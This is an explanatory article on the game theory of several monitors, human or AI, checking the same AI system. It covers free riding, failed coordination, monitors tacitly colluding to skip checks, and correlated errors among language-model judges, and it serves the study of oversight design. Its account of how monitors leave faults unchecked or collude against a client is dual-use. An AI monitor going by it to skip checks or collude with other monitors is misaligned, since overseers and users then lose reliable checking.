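# When several monitors check the same AI system: how their efforts depend on one another and why under-checking can persist

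## How one monitor's checking depends on another's

A monitor is any person, organisation or AI system whose task is to check an AI system or another party's work. AI developers usually use more than one. They hire outside firms to test a model before its release, have their own staff read samples of its output, and use other language models to judge its answers automatically. The practice of using several monitors is older than AI. Banks that lend to the same borrower each monitor it, and some companies have two audit firms sign one set of accounts.

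Each monitor chooses its own checking effort (the time, money or computation it spends looking for faults), and the amount worth spending often depends on what it expects the others to do. A monitor may skip its check because it trusts another to find the fault or, for different reasons, because it thinks nobody else is checking. Adding monitors therefore does not necessarily increase checking, and under some payoffs two monitors let through faults that one working alone would have stopped.

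Game theory analyzes this dependence using the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one per party, from which no party gains by changing only its own choice. Such an equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good for anyone. The same rules and payoffs can produce two or more Nash equilibria, called multiple equilibria, and then the payoffs alone do not determine what will happen. An under-checking equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which monitors check less than those who rely on them would want. It can persist even when no monitor is lazy or mistaken, because each is already doing the best it can for itself given what the others do.

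Glover (2012), in *Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents*, defines efforts as strategic complements if the benefit of a little more effort from one party rises as the others work harder. His example is an interdisciplinary project, where work is most productive when the rest of the team is also working hard. Efforts are strategic substitutes if one party's effort gives the others less reason to work, as in a student group project where anyone could do the job.

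The three games below have two monitors, A and B. Each chooses to check or to skip without seeing the other's choice. Checking lowers a monitor's payoff by 4, and the loss at stake is 10. A fault is present, and checks work perfectly unless the text says otherwise. Each table cell gives A's payoff and then B's, so −4 is better than −10. The fault does not react to the monitors. In inspection games, such as those in Kolokoltsov and Yang's *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015), the monitored party also decides whether to break the rules.

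### Game 1: either check is enough

Both monitors review the same piece of work, and either of them can stop the fault. If neither does, each loses 10.

| | B checks | B skips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A checks | −4, −4 | −4, 0 |
| A skips | 0, −4 | −10, −10 |

If A expects B to check, A skips, because A would lose 4 on a check that changes nothing. If A expects B to skip, A checks, because A loses 4 by checking and 10 by skipping. The same holds for B. The game therefore has one equilibrium in which only A checks and another in which only B checks. It is not an equilibrium for both to check, since either monitor would gain 4 by stopping, or for both to skip, since either would gain 6 by starting.

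The monitors' efforts are strategic substitutes, because checking raises a monitor's payoff by 6 if its partner skips but lowers it by 4 if its partner checks. In an equilibrium where only one monitor checks, the other free rides, getting the same benefit from its partner's effort without making its own.

Free riding does not harm the result here, because one monitor stops the fault and the pair spends 4 in total, the least it could spend. But the game doesn't determine which monitor should do the work, and each would prefer that the other did it. If they have no assigned roles and cannot talk, there is a third equilibrium, called a mixed equilibrium, in which each chooses at random whether to check.

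To find it, let q be the probability that B skips. If A checks, it pays 4 for certain. If A skips, it loses 10 with probability q, so its expected payoff is −10q. A is willing to mix only if the two are equal:

−4 = −10q, so q = 0.4.

By symmetry, A also skips with probability 0.4. Both skip with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the fault gets through 16% of the time. A lone monitor with the same payoffs would get −4 from checking and −10 from skipping, so it would always check. Adding a second monitor therefore raises the rate of missed faults from zero to 16%.

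It has also increased the total loss. Each monitor's expected payoff in the mixed equilibrium is −4, so their combined loss is 8, with 4.8 from checking and 3.2 from damage. That is twice what they would lose if they agreed that A does the checking.

Each monitor may decide firmly whether to check, for reasons the other cannot see, such as how busy it is that day. To the other monitor, the decision looks random, and the calculation is the same as if it had been made by tossing a coin.

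The skipping probability is the cost of a check divided by the loss. If the loss doubles to 20, each monitor skips with probability 0.2 and both skip 4% of the time. Halving the cost of a check has the same effect. Higher stakes help, then, but they never bring the miss rate to zero as long as checking costs something. (With more than two monitors the sums change.)

Assigning the check to one monitor does better. Once both monitors know that A is the one who checks, neither gains by departing from the plan, so it needs no enforcement. Having the monitors choose in turn also works. If B can see what A did before choosing, A will skip the check and B will do it, since B gets −4 from checking and −10 from skipping. A free-rides on B's check, but the fault is still caught.

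Under-checking can occur even in a one-sided equilibrium if checks are imperfect. Suppose a check finds the fault 80% of the time, and the two monitors' misses are independent. The first check is worth 8 to the monitor that makes it, which is more than its cost of 4. A second check would catch 80% of the remaining 20%, so it is worth only 1.6 to the monitor that makes it, which is less than its cost. One monitor therefore checks, the other skips, and a fifth of faults get through. Now suppose a user of the system, who is not in the table, would lose 100 from a fault. The second check is worth 16 to that user, but neither monitor has a reason to make it because their own stake is too small.

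### Game 2: one check is not enough

Now suppose the monitors cover different parts of the system and the fault can pass through either part, so both must check to stop it. If it gets through, each monitor loses 10, and a monitor that checked also loses the 4 it spent on checking.

| | B checks | B skips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A checks | −4, −4 | −14, −10 |
| A skips | −10, −14 | −10, −10 |

If B checks, A gets −4 by checking and −10 by skipping, so it checks. If B skips, A's check is wasted, and A gets −14 by checking and −10 by skipping, so it skips too. The efforts are therefore strategic complements, and there are two stable outcomes, one where both monitors check and one where neither does. Both monitors are better off when both check, but they can still end up with neither checking because neither gains by checking alone.

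Which way a monitor goes depends on how likely it thinks the other is to check. Let p be that probability. A's expected payoff from checking is −4 when B checks and −14 when B does not, or −14 + 10p on average. Skipping gives −10 regardless. Checking is better when

−14 + 10p > −10, that is, when p > 0.4.

This value is the tipping point: the belief about others' checking above which a monitor checks and below which it does not. A monitor that gives its partner a 45% chance of checking will check, and one that gives it a 35% chance will not. (There is a mixed equilibrium here as well, with each monitor checking 40% of the time, but it is not a likely resting place: the slightest shift of belief in either direction sends both monitors to one of the stable outcomes.)

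Raise the cost of a check to 6 and leave everything else alone.

| | B checks | B skips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A checks | −6, −6 | −16, −10 |
| A skips | −10, −16 | −10, −10 |

The same two outcomes are stable, and both monitors still prefer the one where they both check, which gives each of them −6 rather than −10. But the tipping point has moved to p = 0.6, because checking now gives −16 + 10p on average, while not checking gives −10. A check is therefore worth making only if the monitor is fairly confident that its partner will check too.

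John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's concept of risk dominance describes this difference. In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant choice is the one with the higher expected payoff when the other monitor is equally likely to check or not. At a cost of 4, checking gives −9 and not checking gives −10, so checking is risk dominant. At a cost of 6, checking gives −11 and not checking still gives −10, so not checking becomes the safer choice, even though both monitors would be better off if both checked.

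There is a theoretical reason to expect monitors to settle on the safer choice. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) studied games in which each player gets a slightly inaccurate reading of the payoffs. They proved that in games with two players and two actions, the players must choose the risk-dominant equilibrium as the inaccuracy shrinks towards zero. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, give an example with two investors, in which investing pays θ if the other invests and θ − 1 if not, and staying out pays 0. This is Game 2 in different units. θ equals 1 minus a tenth of the cost of a check, so it is 0.6 when a check costs 4 and 0.4 when a check costs 6.

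In rough outline, each monitor has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of what a check costs. If the estimate is above 10, the monitor skips the check whatever its partner does. A monitor whose estimate is just under 10 would check only if it were nearly certain that its partner would too. But the partner's estimate is about as likely to be higher as lower, so there is about an even chance that the partner never checks, and this monitor skips too. That slightly lowers the threshold above which monitors never check, and the same reasoning then applies to a monitor just under the new threshold. The threshold keeps falling until it reaches 5, where an even chance of the partner checking is just enough to make checking worthwhile. At the other extreme, a monitor for which checking costs less than nothing (perhaps because it wants the information anyway) always checks, and parallel steps raise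 the threshold below which monitors always check to 5. Each monitor therefore checks if its estimate is below 5 and skips if it is above 5.

This result depends on each monitor regarding it as possible that the true cost lies outside the range from 0 to 10, even if the actual cost is nowhere near either end. The predicted outcome is unique, but it can still be a bad one. If the cost is between 5 and 10, neither monitor checks, which is worse for both than if both checked. Real monitors presumably do not reason through dozens of rounds of elimination, and Morris and Shin do not claim that they do. They offer the fifty-fifty test as a shortcut for predicting where such games end up.

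Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux (2024), in *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?*, a survey of research on incentive pay, describe a workplace arrangement with the same structure as Game 2. An employer pays two agents a bonus only if both succeed. This makes their choice a stag hunt, named after hunters who can bring down a stag only together. Both agents working is an equilibrium, and so is both shirking. They warn that the lowest bonus that supports joint work leaves each agent indifferent between working and shirking when the other works, so the smallest doubt about whether the other will work makes shirking the better choice. In Game 2 this corresponds to a stake of 4 instead of 10, which puts the tipping point at 4/4 = 1.

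The survey also covers several remedies that apply to monitors. One is to let B see A's choice before making its own. B will do whatever A does, so A is choosing between −4 and −10. A therefore checks, which rules out the outcome where neither checks, without any payment. When nobody can observe the effort of others, Eyal Winter's proposal, as Fleckinger and colleagues describe it, is to treat identical agents differently. The employer offers one agent a bonus large enough to make working worthwhile whatever the other does, and tells the other agent about it. The second agent then needs only the ordinary bonus. A similar approach in Game 2 would be to pay A 5 for the check itself. If B skips, A then gets −9 by checking instead of −10 by skipping. B can now count on A to check, so it checks without being paid. Because A is paid for checking, somebody must be able to verify that it did.

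Morris and Shin point out that in games of this kind, news that everyone hears moves behaviour more than its content seems to justify, because each listener also learns what the others have heard. A public announcement that the cost of checking has fallen from 6 to 4 would affect a monitor's decision by changing both its estimate of its own costs and its guess about what its partner will do.

### Game 3: a miss hurts only if the other monitor finds it

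In the last game, a monitor bears none of the direct damage from a fault but fears embarrassment. Two firms review the same system for a client who cannot judge their work. If one firm reports a fault that the other missed, the firm that missed it loses 10 in reputation or future business. If both miss it, neither loses anything while the fault stays hidden.

| | B checks | B skips |
| --- | --- | --- |
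| A checks | −4, −4 | −4, −10 |
| A skips | −10, −4 | 0, 0 |

If B checks, A prefers −4 to −10 and checks. If B skips, A prefers 0 to −4 and skips. As in Game 2, it is stable for both to check or for neither to check. The tipping point is also the same. Checking always gives A −4 and skipping gives −10p on average, where p is the probability that B checks, so checking is better when p > 0.4. Unlike in Game 2, the monitors prefer that neither checks, because they then get 0 each instead of −4 each. The client wanted the fault found and so prefers that both check.

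Glover uses the term "tacit collusion" for agents settling on an equilibrium because it suits them better than the one their employer intended. They don't need to discuss it. In his example, each of two managers receives a bonus of 10 if his division succeeds and the other's fails. High effort reduces a manager's payoff by 1. Both working hard and both shirking are equilibria, but each manager expects a net payoff of 0 in the first and 1 in the second.

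In Game 3, rewarding a monitor for finding a fault the other did not report removes the bad equilibrium. Suppose the client pays 5 for such a discovery.

| | B checks | B skips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A checks | −4, −4 | 1, −10 |
| A skips | −10, 1 | 0, 0 |

When B skips, A now gets 1 by checking and 0 by skipping. When B checks, A still gets −4 by checking and −10 by skipping. Checking is therefore better for each monitor whatever the other does (a dominant choice), and the only remaining equilibrium is for both to check. The client then doesn't pay the reward, because neither monitor discovers anything alone when both check.

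The reward costs the client nothing partly because the checks are assumed to be perfect. If each check found the fault 90% of the time, independently, each monitor would be the only one to find it 9% of the time even when both worked, and the client would sometimes have to pay the reward. In Glover's example, too, the employer has to pay more. Making hard work the dominant strategy requires raising the bonus from 10 to slightly more than 20, which roughly doubles the expected payment to each manager.

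The reward can be too small or too large. If it is 4 or less, the outcome in which neither monitor checks remains stable, because a monitor that checks alone loses 4 before the reward is counted. If it is above 14, the two monitors have an incentive to stage a discovery and split the reward. One checks and collects it, the other loses 10, and together they end up better off than if both had skipped checking.

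Economists have looked for cheaper methods than a large bonus. Ma, Moore and Turnbull (1988), in *Stopping agents from "cheating"*, proposed one that in theory costs the employer nothing. The employer offers one agent extra options, and by taking one of them that agent signals how much the other has been cheating. The payments are designed to remove the bad equilibrium and keep the good one. Glover describes a variant in which each manager forecasts his own result, and a manager who has shirked does best by predicting failure, which in effect admits the shirking. He also proves that if the employer has separate evidence of each agent's effort, the best dominant-strategy contract pays an agent more when the evidence suggests that he worked and the other did not. The reward in Game 3 is similar, since it strengthens the incentive to check in the cases where the monitors may all be failing to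 check.

An overseer can also create such a game by accident. Glover considers two managers with unrelated projects. Each project succeeds with probability 0.8 if its manager works and 0.6 if he shirks, and effort costs 1. A bonus of 5 for success is enough to make both work, and neither needs to consider what the other does. Headquarters then starts rescuing the projects whenever both are about to fail. Shirking now lowers a manager's chance of a bonus by less, so headquarters has to raise the bonus to 6.25 to keep both working as an equilibrium. But both shirking is now an equilibrium too, and the managers prefer it because each gets 4.75 instead of 4.25. For monitors, the equivalent would be a developer that quietly repairs whatever both reviewers miss and then credits both with a success.

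### Free riding, failed coordination and collusion

The three games can look the same to an outside observer, who sees two monitors make few checks and a fault get through. The table shows how the games differ, using Game 3 without the reward.

| | Game 1: free riding | Game 2: failure to coordinate | Game 3: collusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best choice if the other skips | Check | Skip | Skip |
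| Best choice if the other checks | Skip | Check | Check |
| What a monitor would like best | The other checks alone | Both check | Neither checks |
| Result if B sees A's choice first | A skips, B checks | Both check | Neither checks |

A monitor's response to its partner is enough to distinguish Game 1 from Games 2 and 3. In Game 1, a free rider starts checking when it learns that the other monitor has stopped, whereas in Games 2 and 3 a monitor that learns this stops checking too. A manager who tells each monitor that the other is thorough will therefore get less checking in Game 1 and more in Games 2 and 3.

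Games 2 and 3 are harder to tell apart, and watching how monitors respond is not enough. In both, a check is worth 6 if the partner checks and −4 if it does not, so a monitor guided by its own payoffs behaves identically in the two games for any given belief about its partner. The games differ in how the partner's checking affects a monitor's payoff. In Game 2, a monitor that checks is better off if its partner does too, while in Game 3, a monitor that skips is worse off if its partner checks. One could test for this difference by offering the monitors a shared, reliable record of each other's checks and seeing who objects. Monitors that have merely failed to coordinate should welcome the record because it gives them the assurance they lacked. Monitors that benefit from each other's skipping have something to lose if the client can read it.

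The bottom row of the table shows that letting B see A's choice first solves Game 2 but makes Game 3 worse. In Game 3, A knows that B will copy it, so A skips and both get 0. If B can't see A's choice, uncertainty helps the client. At a cost of 4, a monitor whose partner is equally likely to check or skip gets an average of −5 from skipping and −4 from checking, so checking is the risk-dominant choice. Reviewers who cannot tell what the other is doing may therefore both check as a precaution. It seems sensible to let monitors communicate only when they want the same thing as the client.

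Under-checking can also persist after the reward is added to Game 3. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma in which, whatever the other does, each monitor does better by checking, though both would prefer that neither checked. Fleckinger and colleagues find the same pattern whenever pay depends on outperforming a colleague, and conclude that such schemes are vulnerable to collusion. Looking away was stable without the reward, but now each monitor gains 1 by checking when the other does not. To collude, the pair therefore needs a way to enforce their agreement, such as a side payment, a credible threat, or the prospect of working together again.

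### Shared blind spots

Some joint failures have nothing to do with incentives. Two monitors may check with full effort and still miss the same fault because neither can detect it. Rewarding them for checking will not help, nor will giving each better information about what the other is doing. This is a concern when the monitors are language models, which often learn from similar data by similar methods.

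Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far such errors overlap. They had language models judge which of two responses was better, on pairs with trusted answers, and computed the correlation between the judges' errors (0 if the errors are unrelated, 1 if they always coincide). For ten judges built from five small open-weight models, the average correlation was 0.206. They calculate the effective number of independent judges as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation. The ten judges were therefore equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5, independent judges.

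Better models' errors were no more independent than those of weaker models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right on 91–93% of pairs from one benchmark. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake at 7.7 times the rate that independence would predict. If two judges each err 8% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.64% of items. At 7.7 times that rate, both will be wrong on about 5%, which is not much better than the 8% error rate of a single judge.

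*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time; random guessing among the three wrong options would give one third. Models from the same company agreed more in their errors, and so did more accurate models, even after controlling for company. This matters for monitoring because a model used as a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that errors grow more similar as capability rises, and warns that this could happen just as people rely more on AI oversight.

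Changing the type of judge may not do much to reduce shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares ordinary language models with specialised decision models and finds that the two kinds make correlated errors. The possible causes it lists include overly literal reading by every judge, shared habits from training, and disagreement among the human raters who supplied the reference scores, but its data cannot separate them. Some of the apparent shared errors could therefore come from flaws in the reference scores.

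Mixing strong and weak judges lowers the overlap. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight judges to six frontier ones, the effective number of judges on the same benchmark rose from 1.88 to 3.83. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges from different companies. Independence is useful, but some of the increase came from adding judges that were wrong more often.

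Shared blind spots can still affect whether a monitor chooses to check. In the imperfect version of Game 1, a second check was worth 1.6 to the monitor that made it because it caught most of what the first one missed. If the two monitors tend to miss the same faults, the second check catches less and is worth less than 1.6. A monitor that knows this has even less reason to make the second check, and a client who wants one may gain more by finding a different kind of monitor than by paying the same kind to try harder.

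## Tasks where one check suffices and tasks where every check counts

The monitors in the games above either check or skip. Real monitors also decide how thoroughly to check, and the combined effect of their efforts depends on the task. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian (2004) modelled this for teams of programmers and system administrators who keep a computer system working, using three cases that the economist Jack Hirshleifer had studied in 1983.

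In a total-effort task, reliability depends on the sum of everyone's effort. This roughly describes two reviewers who read different samples from the same pool of transcripts. In a weakest-link task, the least careful check decides the result, as in Game 2. In a best-shot task, the most careful check decides it, as in Game 1. Varian compares the three cases to the defence of a city, which may depend on the total work put into a wall, on the wall's lowest point, or on the highest of several walls.

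### Varian's three cases

Each party i chooses an effort xᵢ, which costs it cᵢ per unit, and receives a value vᵢ if the system works. The system works with probability P(F), where F is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of the efforts. The party's expected payoff is

vᵢP(F) − cᵢxᵢ.

Varian assumes P rises with F but at a falling rate, so each extra unit of effort helps less than the one before. A party working alone adds effort until the benefit of a little more equals its cost, which happens when vᵢP′(x) = cᵢ.

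Varian leaves P general, but a specific form makes the results easier to follow. Suppose effort runs from 0 to 1 and a fault gets through with probability (1 − F)². Monitors A and B each lose 10 if it does. Effort costs A 4 per unit and B 8 per unit, perhaps because A has better tools. For a monitor working alone at effort x, more effort reduces the expected loss at a rate of 20(1 − x) per unit. A would stop where this equals 4, at an effort of 0.8, and let through 4% of faults. B would stop where it equals 8, at 0.6, and let through 16%.

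Now suppose A and B work on a total-effort task, where A wants a total of 0.8 and B wants 0.6. If B starts by supplying 0.6, A adds 0.2. The total now exceeds what B wants, so B cuts back to 0.4 and A raises its effort to 0.4. This continues until A supplies the whole 0.8 and B supplies nothing, which is the only equilibrium. Varian shows that, in general, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and everyone else free rides. If the ratios are equal, any division of the same total is an equilibrium.

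A's effort of 0.8 is less than the two would choose together, because A ignores B's loss. Counting both losses, the best total is 0.9, which lets only 1% of faults through. The shortfall grows with more monitors. Ten monitors like A would still supply a total of 0.8, although the best total for the ten is 0.98. The wrong monitor can also end up doing the work. If B stood to lose 30 instead of 10, B would have the higher ratio and would do all the checking, even though the same effort costs B twice as much as it costs A.

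The weakest-link case works differently because effort above the minimum is wasted. A matches B's effort up to 0.8, and B matches A's up to 0.6. Every common level from 0 to 0.6 is therefore an equilibrium, while above 0.6 B would rather cut back. Suppose both put in 0.3. If A does more, the minimum stays at 0.3 and A gains nothing. If A does slightly less, the minimum falls, and A loses about 14 for each unit of effort it withdraws while saving only 4. B would lose the same amount and save 8. At 0, neither monitor can improve anything alone, because the minimum stays at 0 unless both raise their effort.

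Both monitors prefer the higher levels in the range. Counting the cost of effort, each loses 10 at level 0, A loses 6.1 and B 7.3 at 0.3, and A loses 4.0 and B 6.4 at 0.6. For this reason, Varian considers the top of the range the natural outcome. Even there, reliability depends on the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost, here B. The pair would do best at a common level of 0.7, but B has no reason to go above 0.6.

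Varian treats the best-shot case as equivalent to total effort, with the party with the highest ratio doing all the work. That is one equilibrium in this example, with A at 0.8 and B at 0. In another, B supplies 0.6 and A nothing. A then loses 1.6 on average from the faults B misses. A could catch more of them only by making a more careful check of its own from the beginning, and its best one would leave it with a loss of 3.6, most of it the cost of the check. In the total-effort case, A could add 0.2 to B's work, so B doing all the work is not an equilibrium there. Varian's claim holds when the monitors are different enough. If B's effort cost more than 12 per unit, B's check would be so poor that A would always make its own.

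| | Total effort | Weakest link | Best shot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equilibrium efforts of A and B | 0.8 and 0 | Any equal efforts from 0 to 0.6 | 0.8 and 0, or 0 and 0.6 |
| Faults that get through | 4% | 16% to 100% | 4% or 16% |
| Best efforts for the pair | 0.9 and 0 | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.9 and 0 |
| Faults that would then get through | 1% | 9% | 1% |

(The table leaves out equilibria in which the monitors choose at random.)

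When monitors differ in how hard they find checking, adding more of them has opposite effects in the first two columns. A larger group is more likely to include someone who finds checking easy, which helps when efforts add up. But it is also more likely to include someone who finds it hard, which lowers the best level of checking that a weakest-link group can sustain.

Letting one monitor commit its effort before the other helps in the weakest-link case, where both orders lead to an effort of 0.6. In the total-effort case, the order matters. If A goes first, it does nothing and leaves B to supply 0.6, so the share of faults that get through rises from 4% to 16%. If B goes first, it leaves the checking to A, and the share stays at 4%. Varian recommends that the party with the lower ratio of benefit to cost move first.

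Varian also asks what penalties would produce the best effort. In the total-effort case, a fine is enough. If A pays an extra 10, equal to B's loss, whenever a fault gets through, A raises its effort to 0.9. The fine can go to B as compensation, because B should be doing nothing anyway. In a weakest-link task, fully compensating B for failure would remove its reason to work. Varian therefore proposes a negligence rule, under which a party pays for the other's loss only if it falls short of a set standard of care. If the standard is 0.7 and A meets it, B would meet it too. The rule does not remove the lower equilibria, but the published standard gives both parties a reason to expect the better one.

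### The volunteer's dilemma

A best-shot task becomes harder to organise as the group grows. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed a group in which one volunteer can provide a benefit for everybody and all lose if nobody does. With the payoffs of Game 1, each of n monitors can pay 4 to check, and each loses 10 if nobody checks. As with two monitors, there are equilibria in which one checks and the rest free ride, and a mixed equilibrium in which each skips with the same probability q. Skipping costs a monitor 10 only if the other n − 1 all skip as well, so it is willing to mix when

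−4 = −10qⁿ⁻¹, which gives q = 0.4^(1/(n−1)).

The probability that nobody checks is qⁿ, or 0.4^(n/(n−1)).

| Monitors | Chance that a given monitor checks | Chance that nobody checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 60% | 16% |
| 3 | 37% | 25% |
| 5 | 20% | 32% |
| 10 | 10% | 36% |
| Very many | Near 0 | Approaches 40% |

A monitor mixes only if the chance that all the others skip is exactly 40%, however many others there are. The fault gets through if this monitor skips too, which is more likely in a larger group, so the last column rises. Each monitor's expected payoff stays at −4 for any group size because the extra damage offsets what the monitors save by sharing the work.

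*Redundancy and Reliability* extends the same reasoning to monitors who choose how carefully to watch a system that crashes only if all of them fail. Each monitor becomes more likely to fail as the team grows, because adding colleagues makes a crash less likely at the current level of care, and so each monitor's care does less to prevent one.

Diekmann connects his game to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to act less because others could act. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané described this tendency in 1968 in bystanders to an emergency. The game produces a similar pattern from incentives alone, so finding that people in larger groups do less does not show whether the cause is diffusion of responsibility or incentives.

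In experiments that Diekmann published a year later, people volunteered less often in larger groups, but more often than the equilibrium predicts. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) investigated why in *Let Me, or Let George?*. They told groups of two to eight people that all but one of them had received $10. Anyone with the money could offer to give up part of it, $1 in some sessions and $4 in others, and the member without money would then receive $10 minus that amount. Only the first volunteer paid. Subjects had 30 seconds to volunteer and did not learn whether anyone else had. They could choose in advance to volunteer at the first possible instant or at the last.

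Between 15% and 36% of subjects volunteered immediately, although a purely calculating helper would wait for somebody else. The share depended on the cost of volunteering and on whether volunteers received public recognition. Bergstrom and colleagues call these subjects "let-me-do-it" types, people who want the good deed done and want to do it themselves.

In the sessions where helping cost $4 and volunteers stayed anonymous, 40% of subjects declined when nobody else could help. That share rose to 51% with two potential donors and 55% with seven. Individuals helped less often when others were available, but the drop was far too small to make the larger group less likely to produce a volunteer. If subjects decide independently, the chance that nobody helps is about 26% with two potential donors and 1.5% with seven.

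The effect of eager volunteers on a group of monitors depends on how large the group is. Suppose each monitor in the game above has a 15% chance of being eager, meaning that it always checks, and the rest follow their payoffs. With six monitors or fewer, the eager ones make no difference, because the others count on them and check correspondingly less. With seven or more, the others stop checking altogether, but the chance that at least one monitor is eager keeps growing with group size, so the chance that nobody checks falls to 20% with ten monitors and 4% with twenty. Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, finds a similar pattern for a different reason. If people dislike uncertain odds, the chance of getting a volunteer may fall with group size at first and then reach certainty in larger groups, where some people always volunteer and others never do.

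Bergstrom and colleagues deliberately gave subjects an unlucky person to help. A monitor reading its four-hundredth transcript may feel less satisfaction from helping, and if so, the 15% figure is too high. Bergstrom and colleagues acknowledge that eager volunteers are also less useful when a task needs many people to take part. In a weakest-link task, one reluctant monitor is enough to make the eager ones' work ineffective.

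### Minimum-effort experiments

Laboratory experiments had already produced evidence against Varian's expectation that a weakest-link group will settle at the top of its range. The best-known are those of van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Crawford (1991) describes them in detail in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*.

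Groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates at Texas A&M University each chose an effort from 1 to 7, all at the same time and without talking. A subject's payment for the round, in dollars, was

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

Each subject earned $1.30 if everybody chose 7 and $0.70 if everybody chose 1, but a subject who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Every common effort from 1 to 7 is an equilibrium, as in Varian's weakest-link case, and all subjects are best off at 7. After each round the experimenters announced only the lowest effort.

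First-round choices varied widely, but by the tenth round 72% of subjects had reached the lowest effort. Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, add that by then the group minimum was 1 in all seven sessions.

The students understood the game. Van Huyck and colleagues next made effort free, so that choosing 7 carried no risk, and 84% chose it in the first round and 96% in the fifth. When the researchers restored the cost of effort, 84% dropped to the lowest effort within five rounds. Crawford attributes the collapse to what he calls strategic uncertainty, meaning each student knew the payoffs but could not be sure what the others would do.

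Small groups behaved very differently under the same payoffs. When two subjects played together repeatedly, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds, but effort showed no clear trend when the pairs changed after every round. A subject with a stable partner has a reason to accept a poor payment for a round or two to show that high effort is coming.

Group size matters so much because the more people there are, the more confident a subject must be in each of them. Suppose a subject considers only efforts 7 and 1. Choosing 7 earns $0.60 more than choosing 1 if everybody else chooses 7, and $0.60 less if anybody chooses 1. Choosing 7 is therefore better only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above 50%. With one partner, the subject needs to be 50% confident in that partner to break even. With 15 others who decide independently, the subject needs to be about 95.5% confident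 in each. The required confidence also rises in Game 2 when more monitors must all check. At a cost of 4, a monitor needs to be 40% confident in a single partner, but 80% confident in each of four.

Crawford makes a related point about stability, using a simplified version with two effort levels. High effort by everyone is an equilibrium whether members of a large population meet in random pairs or all play together in one weakest-link group. In random pairs, high effort remains the better choice as long as more than half of the population chooses it. When they all play together, one person switching to low effort makes low effort the better choice for everyone.

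Other researchers have repeated the result. *When and Why?*, Devetag and Ortmann's survey of this research, lists several studies in which groups of 6 to 14 also fell to the lowest effort. Di Girolamo (2015) found that groups of three coordinated better than groups of six.

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil also tried a version in which payment depended on the group's median effort, so that one careless person could not ruin the outcome. Effort in groups of nine then settled at the first-round median instead of collapsing. Devetag and Ortmann warn that the median version also punished large deviations much more heavily than the other version and included some negative payoffs. We therefore cannot tell from the comparison how much of the difference in outcomes came from using the median.

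### What lifts groups out of low effort

In an experiment by Brandts and Cooper, four subjects played the employees of a firm whose output depended on the lowest effort among them. The bonus rate, which set the employees' share of the firm's profits, started low, and firms typically ended up at the worst outcome before the experimenters raised the rate.

Raising the bonus increased effort, as standard theory predicts, but surprisingly, large increases worked no better than small ones. When the experimenters later reduced the bonus, groups that had reached high effort mostly stayed there. A long history of failure weakened the effect of a raise but did not eliminate it. Merely restarting the game did not help.

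Brandts and Cooper conclude that the raise worked mainly as a signal. All the subjects saw it at the same moment and had reason to think the others would respond. Nearly all of them raised their effort, and when enough raised it a lot, the rest usually followed. This fits Morris and Shin's point that public news has extra influence. A client who wants more effort from a group of monitors might therefore do better with a modest increase in the bonus announced to all of them than with a large one offered to each privately. The client would still have to verify the lowest effort, since the bonus depends on it.

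High effort persisted after a bonus cut, but in the earlier Texas A&M experiment it collapsed when effort stopped being free. The Texas A&M groups were about four times as large, which may be enough to explain the difference. Brandts and Cooper's employees could also see every colleague's effort. They had already seen each other pay for high effort, while the Texas A&M participants had only weak evidence that others would pay for it, because choosing 7 had been free.

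Letting people communicate costs less than paying them a bonus. In experiments by Andreas Blume and Andreas Ortmann, which Devetag and Ortmann describe, subjects could only say which action they intended to take, but groups quickly reached the best outcome in games with the original payoff tables. In a two-person stag hunt run by Russell Cooper and colleagues, coordination failure was widespread without communication, still substantial when one player could send a message, and absent when both could.

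Robert Aumann pointed out a limit to this. If a player would gain from persuading the other to take the risky action, whatever the player then does itself, its promise to take that action gives the other little reason to believe it. Experiments have given his argument some support. The problem does not arise in Game 2, because a monitor that skips loses 10 whether or not its partner checks. It gains nothing by deceiving its partner, so its promise to check is believable. In Game 1, by contrast, every monitor has a reason to announce that it will skip.

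A third way to avoid low effort is to start with a small group. Weber notes in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* that large groups never coordinated efficiently in earlier minimum-effort experiments, though many large organisations evidently do. He let small groups establish high effort and then added people who knew the group's history. Some of these groups kept their effort high after they became large, while none that started large did, but coordination eventually broke down in many of the groups that had grown. The speed of growth probably matters. Ranehill, Schneider and Weber (2014), in *Growing Groups, Cooperation, and the Rate of Entry*, found more cooperation with slow growth than with fast, among both original members and newcomers. But they used a public-good game, in which members contribute voluntarily to a common benefit, rather than a weakest-link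 game.

Groups can grow without outside management. In *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination Via Voluntary Group Formation*, subjects could leave a group or merge it with another, and larger groups could earn more. In most communities, large groups with high effort formed around small ones whose members had established maximum effort and trusted each other enough not to panic when effort occasionally dipped.

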